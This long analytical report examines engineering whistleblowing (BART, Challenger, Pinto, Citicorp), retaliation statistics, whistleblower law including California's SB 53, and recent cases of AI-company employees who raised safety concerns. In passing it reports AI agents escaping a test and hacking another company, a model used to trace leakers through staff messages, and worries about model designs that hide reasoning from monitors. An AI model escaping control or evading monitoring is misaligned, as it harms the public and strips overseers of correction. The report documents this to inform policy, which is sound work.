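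LeMessurier was the only one who controlled the design, and only his warning led promptly to a repair. He could tell his client exactly what to weld. A warning may be more likely to succeed when the person who gives it can also fix the fault.

But Ford's engineers also had cheap repairs to propose, and Ford sold the Pinto without them. Authority isn't enough either, since Robert Lund had it at Thiokol and gave in to pressure.

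The strength of the evidence explains little about how the four cases turned out. Ford's crash tests were the most direct evidence of danger in any of them, while LeMessurier was probably wrong about which wind threatened his tower. It may have mattered more that LeMessurier was reporting his own mistake, whereas the BART engineers were complaining about the managers who would have had to act. With only four cases, any of these patterns could be a coincidence.

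Advice from successful whistleblowers has a similar weakness. Weil quotes Robert Sprague, a scientist who rebuilt his career after retaliation, as saying that successful whistleblowers are "compulsive record keepers". Keeping records may be good advice, and Boisjoly's notes helped the Challenger investigation. But Holger Hjortsvang wrote memo after memo at BART and lost his job. Nobody can tell how much records help without also counting the people who kept careful records and failed.

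### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied a larger group of 30 cases, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 items of information. Where they could not establish something, they gave a range. The lower figure counts every unclear case as a no, and the higher figure counts every unclear case as a yes.

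By this method, 57–67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%. At least 87% appeared to have a moral motive, although at least a third also seemed to hold a grudge. Only four people, or 13%, sought anonymity.

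Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, and half went straight outside. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. The BART engineers also started inside their organisation and later went outside it.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small. Even a random sample of 30 from all whistleblowers would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way on the retaliation rate. The lists contain only famous cases, so they don't represent whistleblowers as a whole. They also contain only disclosures that succeeded, so the study cannot show how often disclosure works.

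Beri and Baker think fame partly explains why so few of their whistleblowers were anonymous, since a known name makes a better news story. Fame probably raises the sample's retaliation rate too, because an engineer who loses her job for telling the truth is more newsworthy than one whose boss thanks her. On the other hand, the sample leaves out people whose disclosures failed, and they may suffer more than those who succeed because no scandal vindicates them.

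### What happens to ordinary employees

The US Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) uses a much better sample. The board surveyed random samples of federal employees, whose appeals it hears, in 1992 and 2010. About 13,400 people answered in 1992 (a 64% response rate) and about 42,000 in 2010 (58%).

In 2010, 11% of respondents had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year, and about a third of those had not reported it. Among those who had, 43% said that others knew they were the source. The board asked this group what happened next:

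| Effect on people known to be the source | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Management gave them credit | 9% | 7% |
| Nothing happened to them | 37% | 44% |
| Someone threatened them with reprisal | 12% | 13% |
| They suffered an actual reprisal | 19% | 22% |

Staying unidentified seems to protect whistleblowers considerably, since managers can hardly punish a source they don't know, though they may guess who it is. If nearly all the reprisals fell on people who were identified, only about 9% of everyone who reported something in 2010 suffered one (22% of the 43% who were identified).

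Federal employees fared no worse around the time of the four cases. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) describes a 1980 survey in which 55% of employees identified as the source of a report believed that nothing had happened to them as a result, and about 11% said they had received credit.

The board warns that its surveys measure what employees perceive, and an employee may mistake an ordinary bad appraisal for revenge. But the surveys also miss some retaliation, because the board surveyed people who still worked for the government, which left out most of those whose agencies had fired them for reporting. A survey of BART's staff in April 1972 would likewise have missed the three engineers BART had fired.

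*Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) partly avoids this problem by including reports that people had made in previous jobs. The study covered 17,778 people in 46 public and private organisations in Australia and New Zealand. About 5,000 of them had reported wrongdoing, and 42% of those who had said that managers or colleagues treated them badly as a result. Managers and compliance staff, describing cases they knew about, put the figure at 34%.

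The number was much higher when the question was broader. About 82% of those who reported wrongdoing experienced some repercussion, but this includes stress and lost working time, which can follow a report even if nobody retaliates. About 49% experienced a more formal repercussion, such as a reassignment or a lost promotion. Brown cautions that the sample is probably not representative, because most of the organisations already took a strong interest in handling such reports. Treatment may well be worse elsewhere.

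The same study helps explain why famous whistleblowers fare badly. Managers treated whistleblowers worse the more senior the alleged wrongdoer was, and famous cases often involve accusations against people at the top. Employees also fared worse when their report combined a public-interest concern with a grievance about their own workplace. They fared better when the organisation assessed the risks to them as soon as the report came in, perhaps because the assessment protected them or because well-run organisations are more likely to do one.

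Other estimates of retaliation vary widely. In an international survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2023), 46% of employees who reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation. The organization's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) found that the US rate had risen from 22% in 2013 to 44%. Because the rate can double in about five years, it is a weak basis for predicting what will happen to any one employee.

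At the other extreme, the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up data* for healthcare in England shows signs of harm to the worker in only 3% of cases in 2024/25. These are records kept by "guardians", staff whose job is to help colleagues raise concerns. The 3% probably understates how often people who speak up are eventually harmed, because going to a guardian is a fairly safe route and the guardian may record the case before any retaliation happens.

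### How often a report changes anything

Reports lead to change more often than the famous cases suggest. In Brown's survey, at least 41% of ordinary employees who reported wrongdoing said their organisation had made a positive change as a result. Managers and compliance staff described such changes in 63% of the cases they knew about. Employees often never learn what came of their report, which would make their figure too low. Managers have an interest in believing they handled a case well, which could make theirs too high. The true rate in these organisations is probably between the two.

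Few of these reports were safety warnings like those about the O-rings. Bullying was the most common complaint in Brown's survey, and danger to the public was one of the rarest. In the US federal survey of 2010, about 5% of those who had seen wrongdoing said the most serious example was a danger to public health or safety, while 39% named a badly managed programme. Disciplining a bully or tightening a budget is easier than delaying a launch, so engineers' warnings may succeed less often than these reports did.

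*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) offers one explanation of why a true report can fail in Britain's National Health Service. About once a decade, a public inquiry there has found that managers rejected warnings and punished the people who gave them. Colleagues who back up a report have to give evidence, which exposes their own work to scrutiny. If the problem is widespread, anyone who testifies runs this risk. Colleagues who privately believe the report therefore keep quiet, and protecting the original whistleblower does not make them more willing to speak.

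This is a theory, but there is some evidence that reporting alongside others helps. In Brown's survey, employees said managers treated them better when more people had reported the same wrongdoing, although the managers' own accounts did not show this effect.

Employees also care whether anyone will act on their reports. The Merit Systems Protection Board found that this mattered more to US federal staff than fear of unpleasant consequences when they decided whether to report. In English healthcare, fewer staff trust their employer to act on a concern than feel safe raising one (National Guardian's Office, 2025). An employer that protects whistleblowers but ignores their reports will probably hear from fewer of them.

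### How often the warning is right

Whether a report leads to change doesn't show whether it was correct. Few figures show how often people who warn are right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 comes closer than most sources to measuring this. The commission, which regulates nuclear safety in the United States, investigates concerns from workers, the public and the companies it licenses. From 2020 to 2024 it substantiated about 22% of the concerns about reactors and 47% of those about companies that handle nuclear materials.

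Neither figure measures engineers' judgement, because the concerns also include falsified records and claims of discrimination, and some come from company managers reporting their own staff. An unsubstantiated concern may also be true. Still, although most workers' concerns appear to be mistaken, enough are right that a regulator would be wrong to dismiss them all.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. That is fewer than one award for every 500 tips. But a tip has to be much more than accurate to earn an award, so the ratio is a poor measure of how many tips were true.

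### Why disasters make warnings look reliable

People mostly remember warnings that came before disasters and forget false alarms and faults that someone fixed quietly. Some invented numbers show how much this can distort the record.

Suppose companies release 1,000 products, and 20 of them have a fault that will cause a disaster unless someone fixes it. Engineers warn about 15 of the faulty products. They also mistakenly warn about one in ten of the sound products.

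| | Faulty products | Sound products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers warn | 15 | 98 | 113 |
| Nobody warns | 5 | 882 | 887 |

Only 15 of the 113 warnings, about 13%, are right. Suppose managers act on five of those 15 and fix the products without telling anyone. Fifteen disasters follow, ten of them after a warning. A textbook about these disasters would contain ten warnings, all correct and all ignored. It would make engineers look far more reliable, and managers worse at listening, than they were.

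The engineers' warnings are still worth investigating, even though any one of them is probably wrong. A product they warned about has a 13% chance of a dangerous fault, compared with about 0.6% for a product nobody warned about. If an investigation reliably finds the fault, checking all 113 products would prevent 15 disasters. That is worthwhile if a disaster costs more than about eight times as much as an investigation and repair, and most disasters cost far more than that.

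Challenger is the kind of case such a textbook would include. Quiet repairs like Citicorp's normally stay unknown to the public, and this one would have too if a journalist had not published the story 17 years later.

### Judging a warning after the event

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It would distort judgements about warnings even if every false alarm were on record.

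Anyone who reads Boisjoly's 1985 memo today knows that a joint later failed. The managers on the teleconference knew about the scorched seals, but they also knew that every earlier flight had come back safely. They should still have waited, because the evidence was worrying and a delay would have done little harm. Unlike the belief that they must have known the shuttle would be lost, that judgement doesn't rely on hindsight.

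Hindsight may also have influenced the launch director's later statement that he would have waited, and Unger's view that the Fremont crash proved the BART engineers right.

One way to reduce the bias is to give the original evidence to engineers who don't know the outcome and ask what they would have done. This is hard with Challenger, which most engineers would recognise, but it would work for obscure cases.

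### What it would take to find out

To learn how often engineers' warnings are right, researchers would need a record of warnings made before anyone knew the outcome. The record would have to include what each engineer expected to fail, in what conditions, how soon and with what probability. Hjortsvang's forecast of how often faults would stop BART's trains was specific enough to check, unlike Robert Bruder's complaint about "unprofessional" supervision.

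The record would have to include warnings that managers accepted, warnings of failures that never happened, and failures that nobody predicted. Researchers would also have to keep following engineers who left their jobs, or the record would miss the people who suffered most. Regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already log concerns as they arrive, so they could start by separating technical predictions from complaints about misconduct.

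Warnings that managers act on are the hardest to verify, because the repair removes the fault that would have proved the engineer right. Researchers would have to test or simulate the original design, much as the National Institute of Standards and Technology did for a tower resembling the Citicorp Center.

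## What legal protection exists now that the engineers lacked?

If BART fired its three engineers today, they could complain to the US Department of Labor and ask for their jobs back. The National Transit Systems Security Act of 2007 bars public transport agencies from punishing workers who report hazardous conditions or violations of federal safety law. Other statutes would now protect engineers at Thiokol and Ford. Employees of AI companies have less protection, because American whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of lawbreaking or of hazards in particular industries, and few laws yet limit how dangerous an AI model may be.

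### The four cases under today's law

The 2007 act protects reports to regulators, members of Congress and people with authority to investigate the problem. That last group should include a BART director such as Daniel Helix. Holger Hjortsvang's forecast of stranded trains might not count as a report of a hazard, but the act also protects reports of waste of public money meant for transport safety. BART could still argue that it fired the men for lying about their contact with Helix, but it would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them for the lie alone.

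Today, Thiokol's engineers could rely on a statute that covers employees of NASA and Pentagon contractors. It protects those who reasonably believe they are disclosing gross mismanagement of a contract or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). The statute covers disclosures to Congress and to the NASA officials who oversee the contract, so it would probably have protected a call to Arnold Aldrich the night before the launch. It does not list journalists, so Roger Boisjoly would still have been taking a risk when he spoke to NPR.

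In November 2026 President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch. The order does not override the statute, but National Law Review warns that managers may be unsure how to treat an employee who has been in contact with Congress.

A 2012 law protecting employees of car manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers would now cover Ford's engineers if they reported a defect to their employer or the Department of Transportation. The defect need not break a specific standard, and early Pintos broke no federal rule on rear impacts. Since 2015, an employee whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can also receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. But the 2012 law would not protect engineers for talking to a magazine, as those who spoke anonymously to Mark Dowie did.

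William LeMessurier, the structural engineer for the Citicorp Center, ran his own firm and had no employer to punish him. New York's labour law, which covers reports of dangers to the public, would now protect a welder who told a city agency about the building's weak joints. But city officials already knew about the joints, and the law would not protect a welder who went to a newspaper to warn the tenants, who did not know.

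### One industry at a time

Congress has usually passed these laws after something went wrong. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives two examples from finance. The accounting fraud at Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act.

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of laws for railways, food companies and other industries. Courts in many states fill some of the gaps by barring employers from firing someone for a reason that contradicts a clearly established public policy. This rule is close to the exception to at-will employment that the IEEE requested in the BART case. But employees can rarely tell in advance whether a court will apply the rule to them.

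Industry whistleblower laws work best where regulators already have a term for the danger. A car engineer can report a "defect" because a regulator can order a recall. An AI engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release often has no equivalent term and no regulator that can withdraw the model.

### What California protects

Most frontier AI developers are headquartered in California, where Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of federal, state or local law. They can report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The section does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

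California partly closed that gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that breaking these rules now violates state law, so any California employee can report it under section 1102.5. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish a justification for any material change.

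SB 53 also protects some reports of lawful dangers. The text on FindLaw requires a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

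- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight; or
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 protects reports of these dangers only when they come from "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, that could include anyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors and outside evaluators. Covered employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with authority to investigate. LawAI notes that "federal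 authority" may not include members of Congress, whose threats against Thiokol saved Allan McDonald's career.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. BART's engineers had to find a sympathetic director themselves. However, SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify an employee who reports anonymously.

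If a dispute reaches court, the employee must show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This helps the employee when an employer gives another reason for a dismissal, as Ford did with Harley Copp and OpenAI did with a safety executive it fired in 2026. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, so the employee's lawsuit is a greater risk to a large developer.

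### Did late amendments gut the law?

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every employee. Amendments in early September 2025 narrowed this to employees in safety roles, according to San Francisco Public Press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies were worried about trade secrets and misuse of the protection. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to limit who can receive a report, but a weaker reason to limit who can make one, because the Attorney General could keep a contractor's report just as confidential as an employee's.

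Some of the criticism of SB 53 goes too far, because employees the law covers can report a catastrophic risk before it harms anyone. San Francisco Public Press claims that, apart from predictions of a catastrophe, the law protects safety reports only after harm has occurred, and its comparison with other laws omits that exception, listing employees as unprotected before harm. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do involve actual harm, but that definition determines which employees the law covers. The casualty threshold is also easier to meet than in an early draft, which according to LawAI required a risk to more than 100 people.

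Even so, 50 casualties is a high threshold. Illinois and New York protect employees in every industry who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, with no minimum number of deaths, and New York also protects contractors. Whistleblowers in New York will still have to rely on this existing protection after the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

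### Europe's rules

Since August 2026, employees with contracts under EU law have had enforceable protection when they report breaches of the EU's AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a release that is lawful in California could be unlawful in Europe. Employees can report to the European AI Office through an online tool. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months (Ganz and Koch, 2026, *AI Whistleblowing Law*).

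The directive also protects some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or a breach poses an imminent danger to the public interest.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of an EU code of practice. In it, they promise not to retaliate against anyone who uses information from their work for the company to warn the authorities about systemic risks. The wording seems broad enough to include contractors. But an employee in San Francisco on a California contract would have only the company's promise, not the directive's protection.

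### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security vulnerability, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. They could report to government officials or inside the company, and no employment contract could waive the right. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expect the bill would not cover fears about highly speculative future harms.

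In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains that any one senator can block it. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still arguing over that bill's contents in late November, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add limits on chip exports. If the whistleblower bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

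Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of the lawmakers who wrote it has since been reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules.

Some AI employees may already have federal protection because their employers do government work. Four frontier developers won Pentagon contracts in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The statute that would protect Thiokol's engineers today also applies to Pentagon contractors, and it covers dangers to public safety even when no law is broken. But a court might require the danger to be connected to the contract, so an employee cannot count on this protection.

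### One release, three reports

Suppose a safety engineer at a large developer in San Francisco finds that a new model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, which could kill hundreds of people. The company then releases the model with safeguards that she thinks people can easily get around. It has described its test results honestly and followed its own framework, and the release breaks no law. She could tell a regulator, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, or a journalist.

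| Would the law protect her? | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's section 1102.5 | No, because the release breaks no law | No | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, if she tells the Attorney General or a federal authority | No | No |
| Federal contractor statute | Possibly, if her employer has a Pentagon contract and she tells an official the statute lists | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Yes | No | No |

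SB 53 protects her report to a regulator because she works on safety and the danger is on the law's list. If the model instead helped criminals plan cyberattacks, SB 53 would not protect her, no matter how many people might die, because it covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Her protection also depends on which office she tells. California's Office of Emergency Services collects developers' incident reports, but SB 53 does not protect an employee who warns that office about a danger that breaks no law.

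Her position would be much stronger if the company had lied about the test results. The lie would violate SB 53, so section 1102.5 would protect her, and any colleague in California, for reporting it to any government agency. California therefore protects a wider group of employees for reporting a lie about a catastrophic risk than for reporting the risk.

None of these laws would protect an employee for taking her warning to an outside evaluator, even though the evaluator may understand the danger better than a regulator. SB 53 also would not protect the evaluator's staff if they passed her warning on to the state.

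US law already protects some public disclosures by federal employees. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the US Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some flights. The law he relied on does not cover staff at private AI companies. Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger protection, recommend against asking American lawmakers to protect public disclosures because they say it would be unprecedented, which is not quite right given *MacLean*. If the engineer had an EU contract, she might be able to go to a journalist, but she would first need good reason to think the release broke EU law.

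Federal trade-secret law gives her immunity only if she reports a suspected violation of law in confidence to an official or a lawyer, so she could face a claim for reporting a danger that breaks no law. If she is in the United States on a work visa, losing her job could also end her right to stay while she fights the dismissal. Whistleblower statutes do not explicitly protect equity, which makes up 44–57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic according to self-reported figures that Ganz and Koch cite.

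## What has happened to AI employees who warned?

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI fired at least four researchers who say they had raised concerns about safety or security. In each case, the reported reason was mishandling information. Other AI employees resigned before speaking out, talked to journalists anonymously, or signed open letters with hundreds of colleagues. Much of the record is one side's word against the other's because courts have ruled on hardly any of these cases.

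### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, says he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Harley Copp could testify against Ford partly because he no longer had a job there to lose, but under an agreement like OpenAI's, even former employees have a lot to lose.

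The same month, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He says the real reason was a memo about OpenAI's weak security, which he sent to the board after a serious security incident. By his account, as told by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, human resources gave him an official warning for sending the memo, and OpenAI later told him it was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

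The two accounts are compatible. Aschenbrenner's version implies that OpenAI had another complaint against him and that the memo made the punishment harsher. His worry about spies looks more reasonable now, though being right about security would not show why OpenAI fired him. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* in The Indian Express, staff had been raising security concerns with leaders and the board since before the company released ChatGPT in 2022.

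In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety call for right to warn* reprinted. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away vested pay because of it;
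2. to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let current and former staff raise such concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets; and
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request goes furthest because it would cover employees who give confidential documents to a newspaper, and American law mostly does not protect them.

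Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the accusations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The lack of detail could mean that the signatories had little to reveal or that their agreements stopped them from revealing it.

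### Talking to journalists without a name

In 2026 AIWI published a collection of 22 cases, chosen from more than 70. Six involve people who gave their names. In the other 16, which date from March 2025 to February 2026, insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. Six of the anonymous cases are about OpenAI, and five are about Elon Musk's company xAI.

According to AIWI, the six named people all tried internal channels first, and the company changed something in every case. Three of the six founded organisations, and one still works for the company they criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two court cases and about £10,000 but has not found another job.

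A success rate of six out of six is weak evidence of how most warnings turn out, because AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and chose the cases itself. It also worked from public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. Some of the cases have little to do with advanced AI, such as Jack Poulson's resignation from Google over a censored search engine it was building for China.

The anonymous cases are also mixed. In one, insiders reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. AIWI's summary of them also covers slow progress on Stargate, a data-centre project, which is not really a safety warning.

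AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure. That may be true, but the evidence is weak because AIWI selected both the sixteen anonymous cases from one year and the six public cases from a longer period. Anonymity protects employees only until their managers work out who they are. In another of the sixteen cases, OpenAI's security team reportedly gave a special version of ChatGPT access to staff messages, emails and documents, then used it to compare leaked articles with internal records and work out who could have been the source.

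### From private warnings to open letters

In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company in California, claiming it fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety and bias in its chatbot, Grok (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*).

At OpenAI, two employees gave a warning that resembles the O-ring memos. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress based on *New York Times* reporting. According to the letter, the two told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Months later, in July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

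OpenAI said in October that its new monitoring systems flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the attack. This supports the employees' complaint that better monitoring was needed, but it is not conclusive, because engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what to look for.

Later in July, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development so that safety work could catch up. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of the staff at frontier developers. Wang and two colleagues claimed that nearly 400 of the signatories worked at OpenAI (The Straits Times, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*).

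The letter was closer to a petition than to whistleblowing, because it called for a policy rather than exposing a hidden danger at any one company. It carried weight because so many insiders signed it. Large numbers also protect signers, since a company cannot easily fire 400 employees.

In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. He had been alarmed by a report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on the Hugging Face attack. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed. Two days later President Trump dismissed their calls and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a hoax.

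It is hard to tell how much Coxon's resignation influenced the executives, because the attack and the July letter came first. His warning was also about the whole industry, which may have made it easier for Amodei to agree with than an accusation against Anthropic alone.

### Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers?

Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak lost their jobs around 1 October. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

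Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. People can read this reasoning to find out why a model misbehaved. Balesni and Korbak were worried because some newer designs let a model reason longer while writing less down.

In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an outside safety group, proposed that companies avoid such designs. Balesni shared the proposal with colleagues, helped write a similar one and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI gave him permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

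Korbak dealt with Greenblatt as part of his job. OpenAI had let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak messaged him through OpenAI's system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI investigators looking for the source called in several employees, told Balesni they suspected Greenblatt, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

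The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he was told he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. They believe OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside evaluators.

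OpenAI says the three researchers broke its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with the evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said there had been a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved app, that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company did not object to Wang's access to the email in itself. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or who received it.

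Some evidence supports OpenAI. A real news story prompted the investigation, and its investigators questioned others besides the three. Before the dismissals, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. If signing the July letter were enough to lose a job, hundreds of others would have been at risk too.

The lack of a written explanation counts against OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* acknowledges that an employer can have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss former staff in public. But those reasons don't explain why OpenAI would not tell the researchers privately what they had done, especially after Balesni invited it to write to them.

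OpenAI may also have made an honest mistake. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni wrote that part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation by people who were paranoid and short of sleep. Investigators hunting for a leak would suspect employees who often talked to outsiders and deleted their messages. Safety researchers who work with evaluators could easily fit that description without leaking anything. Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but the deleted messages might have helped clear the researchers.

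### What followed the dismissals

On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged the company to keep its promise to host outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, but no AI company would publicly oppose any of this. The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside groups. Doing so would be better evidence of its sincerity.

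Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November, but the letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI did not have to answer. The group's leader, Greg Casar, had already said on the day the first report appeared that it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams.

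On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The suit could bring out evidence of how executives responded to earlier warnings about monitoring, although it is not about the dismissals. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiries and that the company says it has engaged constructively with his office. No court has tested his allegations.

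The three researchers do not appear to have sued by late November. OpenAI does not seem to have published any answer to the House Democrats.

### How close is the parallel with BART?

The dismissals look strikingly like those at BART in 1972:

| | BART | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who lost their jobs** | Three engineers | Three safety researchers |
| **What they had argued** | BART was supervising its contractors badly | OpenAI should keep its models' reasoning readable and work with outside evaluators |
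| **Contact outside management** | Daniel Helix, a BART director | Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher |
| **What made the dispute public or started the search** | Helix went to the press | The Information's story about Astra |
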